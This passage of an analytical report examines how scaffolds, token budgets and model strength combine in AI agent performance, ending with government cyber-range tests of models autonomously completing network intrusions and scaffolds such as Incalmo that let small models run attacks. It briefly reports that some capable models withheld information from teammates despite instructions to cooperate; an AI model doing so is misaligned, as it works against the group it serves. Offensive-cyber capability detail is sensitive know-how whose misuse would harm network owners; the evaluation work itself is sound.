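A model can also be too weak to gain many points. Suppose a scaffold triples any model's odds of success. A model that solves 5% of tasks then solves 14%, one that solves 37% solves 64%, and one that solves 90% solves 96%. The gains are 9, 27 and 6 points. In general, a scaffold that multiplies the odds by m adds the most points to a model whose own success rate is

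1 / (1 + √m)

which is 37% when m = 3. On very hard tasks, a strong model is usually closer to this peak than a weak one and gains more points. On easy tasks, the weak model is closer. The same two models can therefore change places when the benchmark gets harder.

This may partly explain the GAIA results. In the ordinary loop, Opus scored 83% on the easier questions, where its scaffold gap was 3 points, and 56% on the harder ones, where the gap was much larger. Starace also suggests another explanation, that a poor scaffold leaves more of a strong model's ability unused when the task is hard. He says he can't distinguish between the two with his data.

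Haiku's results allow a rough check. If lost attempts count as wrong, planner-actor-rater multiplied Opus's odds of answering the harder questions correctly by 1.8. The same factor would have raised Haiku's score by 14 points, and it rose by 11. If lost attempts are dropped, the factor for Opus is 4.1, which would have raised Haiku's score by 34 points, but it rose by only 19. Difficulty therefore explains the gains fairly well when lost attempts count as wrong, but leaves much of the larger gains unexplained when they are dropped.

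The structure of the task matters too, especially for scaffolds that add more agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In one, the agents worked separately and the scaffold joined their results. In the others, a coordinator directed the agents, the agents debated, or the team used both methods. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and, in its later version, covered 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark. Each team had the same total budget as the single agent, so each member could do less work.

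In financial analysis, a coordinated team of agents raised the average score from 34.9% to 63.1%. One agent could read company filings while others looked at news and operations. In a Minecraft planning task, a single agent scored 56.8%, while the best team scored 34.6% and the worst 17.0%. A typical job was to look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item. Splitting those few steps between agents saved no work and used up the budget on messages. Across all six benchmarks, the average effect of using a team was close to zero.

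Kim and colleagues concluded from these results that extra agents tend not to help once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks in a benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, single agents averaged 52.2%, and all four kinds of team did slightly worse. Predictions based on this threshold were right for 15 of the 16 pairs of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Similarly, in a smaller comparison of team sizes, Gemini 2.0 Flash improved with up to seven agents, whereas the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from having more than five.

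The threshold is not firmly established. The link between a high single-agent score and a smaller gain from extra agents is no longer statistically reliable once the analysis accounts for the similarity of results from the same benchmark. A model's general ability, measured on other benchmarks, did not reliably change the effect of coordination either. Some results also go against the threshold. On a benchmark of office tasks, a debating team raised the score from 62.9% to 66.4%, although the single-agent score was already above the threshold. On Terminal-Bench, where single agents averaged 34.4%, below the threshold, adding a coordinator lowered the score to 27.8%. In the journal version of the study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) present the threshold as a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

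The threshold also seems to apply only to certain kinds of scaffold. Opus solved 56% of the harder GAIA questions in the ordinary loop, which is above the threshold, but planner-actor-rater still added at least 14 points. In that scaffold, the roles take turns on one shared record of the work, so no information is lost in messages between agents. The planner and rater also didn't have to share a fixed budget with the actor. A stronger model may gain little from a team of equal agents with a limited budget but still benefit from a step that checks its work.

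### Fit between model and scaffold

Headroom and difficulty cannot explain why GPT-5.5 gained so little from planner-actor-rater. Its score on the harder questions rose from 76% to 78%, but would have reached 86% if the scaffold had multiplied its odds by even the cautious estimate of the factor for Opus. The ordinary loop's web browser may have suited GPT-5.5 better than it suited Anthropic's models, leaving less for planner-actor-rater to correct. The loop may also have been closer to the scaffold in which OpenAI trained the model. Starace describes the advantage of planner-actor-rater as depending on model family, not strength, but the experiment can't separate the two very well because it included only one model each from Google and OpenAI.

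On the easier questions, Haiku scored 46% both in the ordinary loop and with planner-actor-rater, but 23% with planner-then-executor, the scaffold in which Gemini did best. Starace does not identify the cause. One possibility is that planner-then-executor commits the model to a plan written before it has looked anything up. A weak model is more likely to write a bad plan, and it can't replace that plan in this scaffold, as it can in planner-actor-rater.

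Even a small change to a scaffold can have uneven effects. In his main experiment, Rodionov changed a single instruction in the general scaffold. The original instruction was to continue until the task was finished, and the new one was to stop and report whenever the agent met a problem or was unsure how to proceed. No person read these reports. A script replied with a reminder of the goal and an instruction to carry on, so the change gave the model a chance to reconsider but no new information.

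On ARC-AGI-3, the new instruction raised GPT-5.5's score by 7.3 points at the lower effort setting and 1.9 at the higher one. GPT-5.6-sol gained 6.5 and 1.4 points at the same settings. The gains varied more with the effort setting than with the model. Rodionov then tried both versions, without further changes, in two other environments. In AGI Maze, a collection of labyrinths, the new instruction helped in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 5.2 points. On Terminal-Bench, the effect ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 2.3. Each figure is an average of only two or three repetitions, so the smallest differences could easily be due to chance. The new instruction also made the agent use more tokens in every comparison on ARC-AGI-3 and AGI Maze.

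Another change in AGI Maze affected the two models differently. In some runs the agent first worked through seven tutorial labyrinths and kept that experience in its history and files. This lowered GPT-5.5's score on the final labyrinth by 2 to 9 points. At the extra-high effort setting, where GPT-5.5 lost 5 to 9 points, GPT-5.6-sol gained about 2. The newer model seems to have made better use of the same experience, although at maximum effort the effect was small and went in both directions.

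Strong models can also fail to use information they already have. Every agent received a description of ARC-AGI-3 that included the instruction to restart a game after losing and otherwise avoid restarting. When Rodionov moved this decision from the model to a script, the score rose by 11 points in the weakest configuration and by 2 in the strongest. The script only applied the stated rule every time, which even GPT-5.6-sol at maximum effort apparently did not do.

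Teams of agents can fail for a different reason, because a capable model does not always share information its partners need. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models on a task in which agents were told to maximise the group's revenue and lost nothing by helping each other. Teams using OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while teams using the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several of the more capable models withheld information even though this gained them nothing. The scaffold that helped depended on why a team failed. Explicit communication rules roughly doubled the results of models that lacked the competence to coordinate, while a small reward for sharing improved the results of models that could coordinate but did not share.

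## Which matters more, the model or the scaffold?

Two analyses from 2026 give opposite answers. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, found that models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in agents' success and the scaffold for 1.5%. Gundlach and colleagues analyzed a public leaderboard and found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance at a given price than models did. The two groups compared very different sets of models and scaffolds, and only the leaderboard analysis held price fixed.

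### Dividing up the variation

Suppose researchers run several models in several scaffolds and record a score for every pair. The variance of the scores is their average squared distance from the overall mean. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a comparison of scaffolds on medical tasks, write each score as a sum:

score = overall mean + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + rerun difference

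The model effect is the difference between a model's average score across all scaffolds and the overall mean. The scaffold effect is the difference between a scaffold's average score across all models and the overall mean. The interaction is how far a pair's average score falls above or below the overall mean plus these two effects, and the last term covers differences between repeated runs of the same pair. Each term's contribution to the total variation is the sum of its squares. If every model runs equally often in every scaffold, the contributions add up exactly to the total.

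In these invented examples, two models each run in two scaffolds:

| Comparison | Weaker model's scores | Stronger model's scores | Model's share of variance | Scaffold's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar models, similar scaffolds | 40%, 50% | 60%, 70% | 80% | 20% |
| One model much weaker | 10%, 20% | 60%, 70% | 96% | 4% |
| One scaffold much worse | 10%, 50% | 30%, 70% | 20% | 80% |

When the models are similar and the scaffolds are similar, the models differ by 20 points and the scaffolds by 10. Variance depends on squared differences, so the model accounts for four times as much of it as the scaffold. Including a much weaker model cuts the scaffold's share to 4%, although the better scaffold still adds 10 points to each model's score. Including a much worse scaffold cuts the model's share to 20%, although the models still differ by 20 points. A variance share therefore describes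 only the models and scaffolds tested, and testing different ones can change it greatly.

### Two similar scaffolds

Ríos-García and colleagues ran more than 25,000 attempts at tasks in eight scientific domains, such as simulating molecules, planning a chemical synthesis and identifying unknown ions in a solution. They used three models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They first tested each model on the facts and reasoning that each domain requires, to measure ability separately from success as an agent. They then predicted the log-odds of success from these abilities, the domain and difficulty of the task, the scaffold and the length of the tool descriptions. Reasoning ability accounted for the largest share of the explained variance, followed by domain and difficulty at 30.1%. In a related calculation that combined reasoning with factual knowledge,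 the model's share was 45.2%.

The models differed widely in ability, but the scaffolds were almost the same. In one, ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls as a single stream of text. In the other, it returns tool calls in a structured format. Both offered the same tools and allowed 20 to 40 model calls per task. Neither had a separate planner, a way of summarising long histories or a team of agents, and the researchers say the scores show what minimal scaffolds can achieve.

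Even so, the choice of format mattered a great deal for one model. Averaging the published scores over all 17 combinations of domain and difficulty gives:

| Model | ReAct | Structured tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4% | 32% |

GPT-OSS does far worse than GPT-4o with the ReAct scaffold but much better with structured calls. On one task, placing a molecule on the surface of a crystal, GPT-OSS scored 0% with ReAct and 100% with structured calls. About 41% of its runs contained malformed output, such as a missing closing tag, and the researchers deliberately did not add software to repair it.

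The 1.5% figure leaves out most of this effect. None of the eight statistical models that Ríos-García and colleagues compared allows the scaffold's effect to differ between language models, so each estimates one average effect across all three. In the six averages in the table, which leave out differences between tasks, the model accounts for 77% of the variance, the scaffold for 5% and the interaction between them for 18%. The model still matters most, but much of the scaffold's effect depends on which model it is used with.

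Another of their experiments gives better evidence that the model matters. The researchers started some runs with steps copied from an earlier successful run. One or two such steps raised the success rate when the task was to build a machine-learning program, but for identifying an unknown molecule or ion, the copied steps helped only when they made up nearly the whole run. On those identification tasks, even very specific help at the start did not make up for the model's weak reasoning.

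### Many different scaffolds at a fixed price

Gundlach and colleagues used data from a project described in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026). The project ran agents on nine benchmarks in programming, web browsing, science and customer service. It used specialised scaffolds for most benchmarks and also tried a general one on several of them. The specialised scaffold for software repair has its own interface for editing code, and the one for scientific data analysis repeatedly debugs the programs it produces. One web scaffold controls the browser through software, while another works from screenshots. These scaffolds differ from each other far more than ReAct differs from structured tool calls.

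Gundlach and colleagues analysed results for 18 models. They first predicted the log-odds of success from the benchmark and the logarithm of the cost. These two predictors accounted for 51.9% of the variance, adjusted for the number of predictors. Adding the identity of the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model.

Holding cost fixed removes much of the difference between models, because stronger models usually cost more. Suppose a cheap model solves 40% of tasks at $1 each and an expensive one solves 60% at $10 each. If spending ten times as much typically adds 20 points across the leaderboard, the analysis attributes the whole difference to spending and none to the model. A scaffold that raised the cheap model to 60% at the same $1 would be credited with all 20 points. Prices on the leaderboard varied even more. A million input tokens cost $15 with Claude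 Opus 4.1 and 10 cents with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

In the strongest cases, switching from the general scaffold to a specialised one gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of performance normally falls about tenfold a year, so these switches cut costs by roughly as much as two years of progress would.

These results depend on the general scaffold used for comparison, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. The researchers note that the specialised scaffolds would have looked even better against one without tools. They also warn that specialised scaffolds may fit their benchmarks too closely to work as well elsewhere. Most of the scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to separate the scaffold's effect from the benchmark's.

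Here too, the ranking of models depends heavily on the scaffold. On GAIA, only about 58% of pairs of models kept the same order when both moved from one scaffold to the other, compared with the 50% expected by chance. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published research, models that ranked higher with a specialised scaffold tended to rank lower with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold.

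### Wider comparisons and repeated runs

Other experiments support the idea that the answer depends on which models and scaffolds are tested. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, from the small GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, on 54 benchmarks. Each model ran in its developer's own scaffold and in one shared by all eight. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, the best and worst models differed by 45 points, and the best and worst scaffolds by 9.

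The scaffold can matter more than the model when the models are of similar strength. In *DeltaScience* (2026), a set of scientific problems, moving the model HY4 from one scaffold to another added 11.0 points, while replacing a weaker model with HY4 in the same scaffold added only 5.1 or 6.0. Some of the scaffold's advantage came from avoiding time limits, but 8.6 points remained when the researchers excluded runs that timed out. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) claims more generally that, among comparable leading models on long tasks, scaffolds often cause as much variation as models or more. The medical comparison falls in between. Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds, and the scaffold and its interaction with the model together accounted for about a quarter of the variance.

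Small differences between scaffolds may also be luck, because an agent doesn't solve exactly the same tasks each time it attempts a benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured this by running seven models in three coding scaffolds, then repeating many of the runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold typically altered the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same as simply rerunning the agent, while changing the model altered 26%. A comparison on 45 tasks would detect even a 13-point difference between scaffolds only about half the time. On 445 tasks, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons.

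The exceptions depended on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, the scaffold OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two on the larger set, probably because it does not prompt the model to continue when a response reaches the maximum length. This ended 34 attempts, 33 of which failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than one of the other scaffolds on the hardest tasks. Liu and Han also cite a comparison in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

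For coding at least, the scaffold seems to matter a great deal when it stops a model from working properly, as ReAct did with GPT-OSS, and much less otherwise. The gaps of up to 28 points between scaffolds on GAIA show that the scaffold can matter more on other tasks, although those scaffolds also had different tools.

### Similar accuracy at different cost

In February 2026 METR tested whether its own general scaffolds lead it to underestimate the time horizons of leading models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR compared two of its scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts and sees the result. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before every action, several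 copies propose actions and several more rate the proposals.

METR found that neither Claude Code nor Codex was clearly better than the scaffold it was compared with. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant. Raising Claude Code's limit from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its result. The test may still understate both products, because people normally check on them as they work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to reply.

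Scaffolds with similar accuracy can use very different amounts of computation. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, tested two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For each model, the scaffolds' success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points. But with Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task and OpenCode used 1.15 million, roughly 40 times as many. The ratio was similar with the other model, MiniMax M2.5.

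Part of this gap may come from differences in how the scaffolds count tokens, a possibility Vats and Golev mention. Goose averages under 800 tokens per turn, which is surprisingly low if every turn resends the instructions and the growing history. The cost gap may also be smaller than the token gap, since many providers charge less for input they have recently processed.

Liu and Han allowed for those lower charges and found smaller gaps in cost. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more per attempt than the cheapest. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the difference was three- to fourfold, and the extra spending did not detectably improve accuracy. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, while the minimal scaffold mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. But mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because the model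 took more steps and the history grew with each step.

### Measuring a scaffold in training compute

An older approach measures the gain from a scaffold by how much extra training would bring the same improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) call this the compute-equivalent gain in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Suppose a technique improves the performance of a model trained with an amount of computation C. If reaching the same performance without the technique would take C′, the gain is C′ / C.

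Davidson and colleagues give the example of LATS, a scaffold that explores possible actions as branches of a tree, tests the code the model writes and continues from the most promising branch. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, GPT-3.5 in LATS outperformed GPT-4 with a simple prompt containing a few solved examples. They estimate that OpenAI used about ten times as much computation to train GPT-4 as GPT-3.5. Matching GPT-3.5 in LATS through extra training would therefore take more than ten times as much training computation, so the compute-equivalent gain is above 10. This measure doesn't include the computation used to run the model, and LATS needed about 80 times as much of that for each answer.

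Later summaries give different ranges for this study. Gundlach and colleagues describe some of the techniques as equivalent to a 10- to 100-fold increase in training compute. The study itself reports gains above 5-fold for most techniques and above 20-fold for some. Its estimates run from no gain on some tasks to more than 3,900-fold for training a model to follow instructions. The highest estimates come from techniques that change the model by training it further. For techniques that leave the model unchanged, the main estimates are lower bounds of 9-fold for chain-of-thought prompting, 10-fold for LATS and 26-fold for adding solved examples to the prompt, each on selected benchmarks.

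Davidson and colleagues took their data from other researchers' experiments and have little confidence in any single estimate. They could not calculate a gain for two of the three kinds of scaffold in their summary. The measure also fails when a model can't do a task without a scaffold. For example, an agent may run chemistry equipment through its scaffold, but no amount of extra training would give the model access to it without one.

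### Simple loops and joint training

Newer models often need much simpler scaffolds than LATS. The minimal scaffold in Liu and Han's experiment gives the model one tool, a command line, and doesn't shorten long histories. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 37 of the 45 hardest tasks with this scaffold, and 36, 37 and 36 in three runs with Claude Code. Removing Claude Code's file-editing tools, or using a version from a year earlier, changed the result for Claude Opus 5 by no more than one task.

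One reason is that developers have trained models to do some of what scaffolds used to do, such as reasoning through a problem before acting. Another is that models have fewer limits for a scaffold to work around. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested a scaffold that shortens old tool results and intervenes when the model repeats itself or stops making progress. With a context window of about 20,000 tokens, the scaffold raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. With a much larger window, it made little difference on the same benchmark.

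Scaffolds may not always matter less for better models. *Harness-Bench* (2026) compared ten models in seven scaffolds. On one measure of success, models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds, with a correlation of −0.73. When only complete success counted, the correlation was +0.16, which is too weak to show a trend with ten models.

Developers also train models inside particular scaffolds, so the resulting gain depends partly on using that model with that scaffold. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) notes that the examples used to fine-tune open-weight coding models are collected almost entirely in one scaffold, OpenHands. Liu and Han cite a finding from the same project that models trained on one scaffold's examples lose up to 29 points when moved to another. In *CoTrace* (2026), further training helped a model solve 10 to 12 more tasks on one benchmark, in the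 scaffold that the researchers had developed alongside it. Almost none of the gain remained when they changed both the benchmark and the scaffold.

Such training can carry over to other scaffolds if it teaches something general. Thangarajah and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a small set of examples that included explicit planning. All the examples were recorded in one scaffold, but the model also improved in others. It had partly learned to do the planning that used to be part of the scaffold.

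Joint training also makes it harder to judge a scaffold by swapping it while keeping the model fixed. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) describes an experiment in which a new scaffold let a model send several mouse clicks at once. This slightly raised the best possible result, but the existing model did worse because it had not been trained on the new format. After further training in the new scaffold, it did better than a model that had continued training in the old one. Comparing the scaffolds without retraining the model would have made the better one look worse.

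Researchers can also adapt the scaffold to the model. *MoHA* (2026) did this for agents that answer questions about long videos. Qwen3.5-27B scored 53.9 in a common starting scaffold, 65.2 in a scaffold adapted to it, and 50.4 in one adapted to GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 scored 66.2 in the starting scaffold and 77.3 in its own adapted scaffold. The difference between the models was 12 points when each used its own adapted scaffold, so an experiment that used only GPT-5.5's would have overstated the difference, at 27 points.

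It is less clear how much leading companies gain from training models in their own products. Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, and Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic improves the models and Claude Code together, though they say their data cannot show this. METR found no advantage for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5. Liu and Han found that Claude Code led by about 2 points with Claude Opus 5.5 on their larger set of tasks, but the difference could be due to chance.

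The answer also affects how much a stolen scaffold is worth. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a scaffold tailored to one model is of limited use without that model, while one that works with any model could improve many systems. The software behind Claude Code leaked by accident in March 2026. If a minimal public scaffold can match it on coding tasks, as one did in Liu and Han's experiment, the leak probably added little to what other people's coding agents could already do.

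## How do model and system gains combine in tests of computer attack?

In tests of computer attack, newer models have generally gained more than older ones from a larger inference budget, but one specialised scaffold made the choice of model matter much less. The most detailed evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing attacks and defences, and measures how far an agent gets without human help.

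### A corporate network and an industrial one

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two cyber ranges. The Last Ones imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The agent starts with access to the network and must complete a 32-step attack that ends with stealing data from a protected database. Cooling Tower imitates an industrial control system and has seven steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reuses results from The Last Ones and describes its scaffold as a standard ReAct loop with security tools. The scaffold also summarised long histories.

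With a budget of 10 million tokens, the oldest model, GPT-4o, completed an average of 1.7 steps of the corporate attack, and the newest, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 9.8. Each generation did better than the one before it at the same budget. Raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens, which takes no technical skill, increased progress by up to 59%. The best single run reached 22 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about six hours. On the industrial range, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps.

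At 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Raising the budget tenfold, from 10 million tokens, added about six steps for the best model of the time, while 18 months of new models had added eight at the smaller budget. The number of steps rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling gave Opus 4.6 a little under two more.

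### Do newer models really gain more from a larger budget?

The 59% gain, the largest of any model, suggests that a better model makes extra budget more valuable. It matches Opus 4.6's rise from 9.8 to about 16 steps, allowing for rounding. If the figure is for Opus 4.6, the model that started highest also gained the largest percentage. It must then have gained the most in steps and log-odds too, so the choice of scale can't explain the result.

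However, the comparison covers only the more recent models, because GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 never ran beyond 10 million tokens. Several of the averages at 100 million tokens also come from just five runs.

Floor and ceiling effects could produce a similar pattern, and both appear on this range. McFadyen and colleagues examined five models released between September 2025 and April 2026. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, stopped improving before 100 million tokens, apparently because it lacked the ability to go further. The newest, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, levelled off much closer to the end of the attack. The other three models were still improving at the limit.

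The floor is a real limit on the system, since more tokens don't help a model that can't complete the next step. The ceiling comes partly from the test, because a run that completes all 32 steps can't show what the model would do with a larger budget on a harder network.

AISI has more data on short tasks, in which an agent has to find a weakness in one system and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests that AISI ran with the security company Irregular. Recent models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allowed, while older models gained less. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

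McFadyen and colleagues measured this trend in ten models on 71 such tasks. For each model, they calculated how many percentage points it gained from each tenfold increase in tokens, starting at the budget where it first solved more than 5% of the tasks. The rank correlation between this gain and the model's release date was 0.94, where 1 would mean that every newer model gained more than every older one.

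That correlation is weaker evidence of an interaction than it looks. In this invented example, a tenfold budget adds exactly 1.5 to the log-odds of both models, so budget and model do not interact on that scale:

| | Tokens needed to solve 5% of tasks | Success at 50 million tokens | Average gain per tenfold budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1 million | 40% | 21 points |
| Newer model | 100,000 | 75% | 26 points |

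The newer model gains more points per tenfold increase in token budget only because it starts solving tasks on a smaller budget. More of its gains up to 50 million tokens therefore fall in the middle of the success-rate scale, where the same change in log-odds produces a larger change in points. In the real data, gains and success at the largest budget had the same correlation with release date, 0.94, so the correlation for gains may add little information.

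Time horizons provide a better test because they aren't limited to a range of 0 to 100%. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, a factor of six. For the strongest models at the time, the horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14, a factor of seven.

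Over the past year, the trend in these horizons was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons at the smaller budget doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, the ratio of larger-budget to smaller-budget horizons would nearly triple in a year. The ratio would stay the same if model and budget had independent effects, so this is the best evidence that they interact.

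The size of the effect is much less certain. The longest of AISI's short tasks takes an expert 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation. Only six tasks take eight hours or more. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that, without the limit of 2.5 million tokens, success rates were too high to calculate horizons.

A likely reason for the interaction is that longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found that the minimum number of tokens rises roughly in proportion to the time a person needs, so a low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. A strong model may fail those tasks only because it runs out of tokens, whereas a weak model would have failed them anyway. No model completed The Last Ones on less than 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded no complete attacks for any model. Other factors also limit the models,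 because twenty times as many tokens lengthened the horizons only six- or sevenfold, rather than about twentyfold.

The interaction also depends on how the agent divides its budget. On five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that had the same total budget. Newer models tended to gain less from the split on all five, and three of them did worse with it on a set of advanced mathematics problems. Newer models get more out of one long attempt, so they need fresh starts less. Better models thus appear to increase the gains from longer runs and reduce the need for repeated ones, although the researchers didn't test splitting the budget on cyber tasks.

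A larger token budget helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or testing whether an attack has succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, letting the model answer repeatedly added 25 points when the scaffold indicated whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it did not. AISI's cyber tests also notified the agent when it had succeeded. But more tokens don't always help, even when the work can be checked. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of coding tasks with automatic tests, raising the budget from 16 to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points.

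AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of individual tasks, depending on the collection of tasks.

### Scores of the newest models

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. Three months later AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), which also gives scores for several other models. All results below are for budgets of up to 100 million tokens.

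| Model | Average steps out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 11 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | None |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Best US models by July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

The best models completed 1.7 times as many steps on average as Kimi K3 but finished the whole attack six or seven times as often, as one would expect for an attack that requires a long chain of steps.

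A later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be due to chance. But the later version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The first version got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of that range.

AISI has since built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted route through the network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11, because an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth.

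Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. It also reports that a set-up error gave the model a head start. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results don't show what the public could do with them.

The Zero Energy scores show a large gain from the model but are little help in working out how that gain combines with budget. One model always failed and two always succeeded, so the scores don't show how much a different budget would change each model's results. Twelve successes in twelve runs are also compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%.

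Other tests show a smaller gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, average success on complete attack scenarios rose from 27% to 59%, about a fourfold increase in the odds. On attacks against real software and hardware, it rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in Elite, the most difficult category. Much of the gap on Zero Energy may come from its length and difficulty, because a long, hard test can separate two models much more sharply than one on which both sometimes succeed.

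### Improving the system around a weaker model

People who can't get a leading model can still improve the system around a weaker one. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this might help with very little computation. The study used one open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, and at most eight hours on a single H100, a powerful AI chip. It allowed no help from a stronger model or outside information.

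The researchers tried five ways to improve the agent. It could make more attempts, take more steps in each attempt or rewrite its instructions after a failure. Before the test, the model could also redesign its scaffold or train further on its successful attempts. On 36 test tasks from a competition for high-school students, performance rose by more than 40% over the baseline.

Further training, one of the five methods, creates a new model, so it isn't a system-level gain. More attempts and more steps both helped, but with diminishing returns. The study used only one model, so it can't show whether a stronger one would gain more or less. Its main lesson is that a published model's score in its original scaffold may soon be out of date, even if nobody releases a better model.

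A purpose-built scaffold can make a larger difference. *Incalmo* (2025) describes a software layer that lets a model direct an attack in broad terms while ordinary code works out the details. In tests, the system reached its targets in 37 of 40 simulated networks. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15. Leading models of the time largely failed without the layer, even with the best existing methods.

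The layer mattered more than model size. Even with Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, the system succeeded on most of the networks. The scaffold can substitute for a stronger model here because its code does work that weak models do badly, as in some of the theory-of-mind scaffolds. Such a layer probably helps less when an attack requires something the layer's developers did not foresee.

Newer models may not need a layer like Incalmo. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in a standard loop, although the loop included some specialised security tools. The two studies used different networks, so this result doesn't show how much Incalmo would add to Mythos Preview. Incalmo could still make attacks cheaper or more reliable.

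A low price can't always make up for a weaker model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run on a cyber range at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. One Opus run therefore costs as much as about 70 DeepSeek runs. But DeepSeek made less progress than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the range called The Last Ones, and many runs that stop at the same obstacle may be no better than one.

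GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell from these runs whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan. A scaffold that keeps track of the plan could help if the problem was planning, but might do little if the model lacked the skill.

### Attack and defence at the same cost

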